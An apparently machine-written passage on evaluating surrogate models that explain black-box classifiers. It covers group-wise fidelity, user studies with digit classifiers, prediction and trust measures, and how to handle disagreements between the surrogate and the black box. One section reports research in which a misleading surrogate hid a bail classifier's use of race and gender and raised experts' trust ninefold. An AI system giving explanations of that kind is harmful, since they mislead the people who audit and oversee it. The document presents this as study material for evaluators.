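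Evaluators should report fidelity separately for each affected group. Suppose a twin matches the black box on 855 of 900 applicants from a majority and on 65 of 100 from a minority. Overall fidelity is 92%, but it is 95% for the majority and 65% for the minority. Evaluators should also compare how often each model refuses each group. If the black box refuses 40 of the 100 minority applicants and the twin refuses 25, the twin understates how often the black box refuses them. Because Aïvodji and colleagues found that fidelity alone is a poor way to detect a misleading twin, any claim that a system is fair should be based on the black box's own decisions.

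*Unifying VXAI* lists other breakdowns: fidelity for each class when one answer is rare, the precision of each rule in a rule set, and fidelity near the case being explained for a local twin. It is also useful to check fidelity on cases where the black box disagrees with a simple model trained on the true answers, because there the twin has to explain something specific to the black box. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, the twin matched the network closely but missed what made the network more accurate than simpler models.

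All of these results should come from data that the builder didn't have when fitting or choosing the twin. A random part of the original records is the minimum, but if two features always move together in the bank's records, they will also do so in any sample from them. Data from another year or another branch are better, because the features may be less closely linked there. The evaluator should fix the list of tests in advance, so that nobody can drop the ones the twin fails.

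Finally, the evaluator needs direct access to the black box that makes the real decisions. A file of inputs and answers from the builder allows a check of fidelity, but only on cases the builder chose, and it doesn't show how the black box responds to changed inputs. Most of these tests don't require access to the internals, but any claim about the steps inside a network does. The evaluator should also record the date of each test. *Surrogate Fidelity*, the study of open and closed language models, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in five consecutive runs, but their correlation with results from about two months earlier was only .925 because the model behind the interface had changed.

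## What people learn from a twin's explanations

A twin can pass all of these tests and still be useless to the people who read its explanations, because none of the tests involves a reader. Researchers who tested explanations on people have measured four outcomes.

| Outcome | What people do |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Say what the black box will answer on a new or altered case |
| Error detection | Say whether an answer from the black box is wrong |
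| Trust | Rate how far they would rely on the black box |
| Liking | Rate an explanation's helpfulness, or choose between two explanations |

Researchers can score how well people predict the black box's decisions and how well they spot its mistakes, because both tasks have right answers. A trust rating is harder to judge, because more trust is an improvement only if the black box is reliable. People can also do well on one measure and badly on another. A loan officer who learns that the black box refuses everyone under 25 can predict those refusals without noticing that many of them are mistakes. A more experienced colleague may spot the mistakes without knowing what causes them.

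### Similar cases and misread digits

Most trials of case-based twins use handwritten digits. Participants see an image and the network's answer, and some groups also see the training images that the twin retrieved as most similar. All participants then rate how correct the answer is.

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments with 349 people in all. In both, people who saw similar cases judged wrong classifications to be more correct than people who didn't see them did. Trust in the classifier fell as its error rate rose above 4%.

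*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies with error rates from 3% to 60%. Participants were asked whether each answer was correct and reasonable, and how much they trusted the whole system and were satisfied with it. The explanations affected only how people saw errors, which they still recognised as errors but judged less wrong. Seeing the cases didn't improve trust, which fell from an error rate of 3% onwards. The two papers may share some experiments, so they don't provide five independent confirmations. The difference between 3% and 4% probably means little, since each study could try only a few error rates.

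The result on trust is less discouraging than it sounds. A classifier that makes more mistakes deserves less trust, so explanations that kept trust high regardless of the error rate would do harm. Adults can also see for themselves when a network has misread a familiar digit.

People lose this advantage when they don't know the subject. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, asked 96 English speakers to judge the network's answers for 21 ordinary digits and 21 digits in Kannada, an Indian script they didn't know. The network had misclassified nine digits in each set. Each answer came with three similar cases.

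| | Ordinary digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct answers | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Errors that people identified | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of the cases when the answer was wrong | 3.49 | 3.71 |

People rated the cases explaining wrong answers as slightly more helpful in the script where they missed most of the errors. Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations didn't improve error detection in the unfamiliar script. Their design can't establish this, because everyone saw explanations and there was no comparison group. It does show that similar cases didn't make up for the missing knowledge. Trust was about the same for both scripts, perhaps because an error rate of 43% is far above the level at which trust had fallen in the earlier studies.

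In their 2025 trial, Ford and Keane compared two ways of choosing the cases. Ninety-eight people judged 36 Kannada digits, half of which the classifier had misread. One group saw the nearest cases and the other saw cases typical of the predicted class. Typical cases lowered the average rating of wrong answers from 2.83 to 2.49 and left the rating of correct answers at about 4.3. The share of right judgements rose from 65% to 70%, and people took 12.9 seconds per item instead of 15.7. Ratings of helpfulness, trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly.

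This is the best evidence so far that a better choice of cases helps people detect errors. But the typical cases may be the same for every digit in a predicted class, so a printed chart of the script might have worked just as well.

### Understanding an error or excusing it

Suppose the network misclassifies a "9" as a "4", and the twin retrieves three 4s whose tops are almost closed. A reader might see what caused the mistake and find it understandable. Or the three 4s might just make "4" look like a fair answer. Either reaction could lead the reader to rate the error as more reasonable, so the rating can't be used to tell them apart.

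A prediction test would distinguish people who understand the network's error from people whom the retrieved cases have merely persuaded. One group studies digits with the network's answers and the retrieved cases, while the other sees the same digits and answers without the cases. Both groups then predict the network's answers on new digits, with no explanations. People who understand the error should expect the network to misread other 9s with nearly open tops. People who were merely persuaded should predict no better than the group that saw no cases, and may accept more errors as correct.

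The new digits have to include many that the network misreads. The networks in the 2022 study were right about 96% of the time, so on ordinary digits people could predict about 96% of the answers just by reading the digit, without learning anything about the network. If the network misreads half of the test digits, that strategy scores 50% at most. A third group could study randomly chosen 4s instead of the retrieved ones. If the random 4s raised the ratings just as much, the retrieval would have contributed nothing to the effect.

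The digit studies collected ratings and judgements of correctness, not predictions, so the question is still open. There is some reason to suspect that the explanations persuade people, because the retrieved cases almost always come from the class the network predicted, even when the decision was close.

### Predicting what the model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether several kinds of explanation helped 32 students predict a model's answers. The students had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one test, they saw 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers on new cases, then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In another, they predicted the model's answer after a change to the input. The researchers balanced the cases so that nobody could succeed by guessing the true answer.

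The table shows the change in correct predictions, in percentage points. The first two columns divide the students' answers by type of data, and the last two by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (local linear twin) | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor (local rules) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype (a typical case) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
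| Several methods combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data and the prototypes' gain on altered cases were statistically significant. The study made 20 comparisons, counting a fifth method that isn't in the table, so chance alone would produce about one significant result. The prototypes also came from a network that classifies by comparing inputs with learned examples, so their gain is weak evidence about a twin for a separate black box. LIME's gain on tabular data is therefore the only encouraging result for twins, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 20 points. Students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them. None of the methods was a decision tree fitted to the black box.

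A more recent trial varied how correct the explanation was. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, simulated a classifier that sorts curves by whether a short stretch contains a peak or a valley. Random bumps of similar size hide this stretch, and a heat map is meant to show where it is. The 200 participants were split into four groups, for which the marked stretch overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the classifier's answers on 20 more.

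| Overlap | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | Named the right rule | Said they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

When the overlap was 70% or less, people predicted the AI's answers little better than chance, yet about two in five said they understood how it worked. The difference between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive. Even with a perfect heat map, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers. Of those 23, nine named the wrong rule and two named none. So a person, like a twin, can predict a classifier's answers well and still be wrong about the reasons for them.

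These heat maps resemble a local twin's output, but they mark only where to look. A linear twin also gives the direction of each feature's effect, which might make prediction easier. Every group saw a heat map, so the trial doesn't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none. The overlap measures whether the reasons are correct, not how often answers match, so a builder can't look up a twin's fidelity in the first column.

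Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, avoided the problem of mismatch by using a transparent model, an explainable boosting machine that predicts hourly bike rentals. They deliberately trained it on too little data, which made it predict more rentals in high winds, among other faults. In this pilot, 42 people studied the model's curves and 16 examples, then answered multiple-choice questions. They got 48% right on how the model works (guessing would give 20%) and 33% right on where it goes wrong (guessing would give 17%). If people guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 35% of the answers in the first set and 20% in the second.

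Participants' rental forecasts were still better than the model's, with an average error of 99 bikes against 121. The study had no group without explanations, so common sense about the weather may account for much of that advantage. A chatbot that answered questions about the model helped no more than a fixed list of questions and answers. Participants spent 74 minutes on the study on average and still missed most of the model's weak spots, even though its explanations were exact. People reading a twin's explanations face the same difficulty, and the twin also doesn't always match the black box.

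### Trust and liking as evidence

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether a misleading twin could lead experts in law and criminal justice to trust a classifier they would otherwise reject. The classifier decided who was too risky for bail, partly by race and gender. Its rules were readable, so the researchers could show them to experts directly and ask whether they trusted the classifier. They also built a rule-set twin that left out race and gender and used features the experts expected, such as earlier time in jail. Experts who saw this twin were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier as experts who saw its actual rules. Judged by trust, the twin was a successful explanation, but it was dangerous because it hid the classifier's use of race and gender.

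Explanations can also lower trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), a study of 327 people, low-fidelity explanations reduced trust in a moderately accurate system, but high-fidelity ones did not. Both kinds reduced trust in a highly accurate system. Lower trust is a bad result if the system deserved that trust, so a rise or fall in trust is hard to interpret without testing whether people rely on the system's correct answers.

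Preferences are even weaker evidence. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues asked 455 people to choose between pairs of explanations, collecting 4,970 choices in all. When similar training examples were one of the two options, people chose them 89.6% of the time for images, 84.8% for heartbeat recordings and 70.9% for audio. For text, people preferred LIME's highlighted words, choosing them in 70.4% of the comparisons that included them. The study didn't test LIME on audio or heartbeat recordings, and it didn't cover tabular data.

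The heartbeat result should make a builder cautious about relying on people's preferences. The average person can't read such recordings, so the researchers gave participants the true label in attention checks. Most of the large majority who preferred similar examples therefore couldn't have told a good example from a bad one. Preferences are useful for choosing between explanations that have already done equally well on prediction or error detection.

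### When the twin and the black box disagree

When the two models give different answers, whoever runs the twin system has to decide what happens next. Part of that decision depends on how often the black box is wrong in those cases. For a two-class problem, the share of disagreements in which the black box is wrong is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{A_B - A_T}{1-F}\right)$$

If the two models are equally accurate, the black box is wrong in half of their disagreements. The more its accuracy exceeds the twin's, the weaker a disagreement is as evidence that the black box is wrong. The table compares the earlier seven-test tree example with counts reconstructed from Lal and Mithal's car data.

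| | Seven-test tree | Car data |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 346 |
| Disagreements | 80 | 17 |
| Disagreements in which the black box is wrong | 15 (19%) | 8 (47%) |
| Share of all the black box's errors | 15% | 62% |

Withholding the explanation is the easiest option. It keeps people from seeing a reason that belongs to a different answer, which matters because the heat-map trial suggests that many readers would believe they had understood a poor explanation. But it leaves people without any explanation, and it makes the twin look better than it is because they see only the cases where it agrees with the classifier. The operator should therefore publish how often it withholds explanations.

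The operator can also show the disagreement, for example by telling a loan officer that the black box refused an applicant whom the twin would have approved, and why. Bayrak and Bach's twin does something similar when it presents a case as a contrast. Such a message warns an expert and gives them a specific point to check. But people may side with the twin because they can read only its reasons. In the seven-test example, siding with the twin would be wrong in 65 of 80 disagreements. None of the trials above measured how people react to such a message, so anyone who plans to use one should test it first.

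Sending the case to a person costs the most, and how much it helps depends on the numbers in the table. If a reviewer classified all 17 cars correctly, accuracy would rise from 96.2% to 98.6%. In the other example, reviewing 80 cases would raise it only from 90% to 91.5%. The reviewer also has to know the subject. People who identify 43% of errors, as with the Kannada digits, would miss most of them.

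Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, automate this choice. They train a second classifier to score the quality of each explanation. If the score is below a threshold, the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation and leaves the decision to a person. The operator can set the threshold to match the reviewers' capacity, so that a team able to handle 300 of 10,000 cases gets the 300 with the lowest scores. The operator can also set it to reject the same share of explanations as were poor in the training data.

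On five data sets with simulated judgements of quality, the scores separated good explanations from poor ones with an AUC between 0.67 and 0.99. The usual practice of handing cases to a person when the black box is unsure did worse. Its AUC on sleep data was 0.24, so the black box tended to be more confident when its explanation was poor. An operator therefore can't rely on low confidence to find the cases that need a person.

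This method also catches poor explanations when the twin and the black box agree, which comparing their answers can't do. But it counts an explanation as poor if users would find it implausible, so a truthful explanation that a bank's classifier relied on an applicant's race could get a low score. The operator would be right to send the case to a person, but should keep the rejected explanation because an auditor would want to see it.

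For an internal audit, it makes the most sense to show where the twin and the black box disagree, so the auditor can see where the twin's explanations fail. Withholding the explanation in those cases is enough when little depends on the decision and nobody is owed a reason. A refused applicant with a right to a reason needs a person to decide the case afresh. If the reviewer only writes an explanation for the black box's refusal, that explanation may be no more accurate than the twin's.
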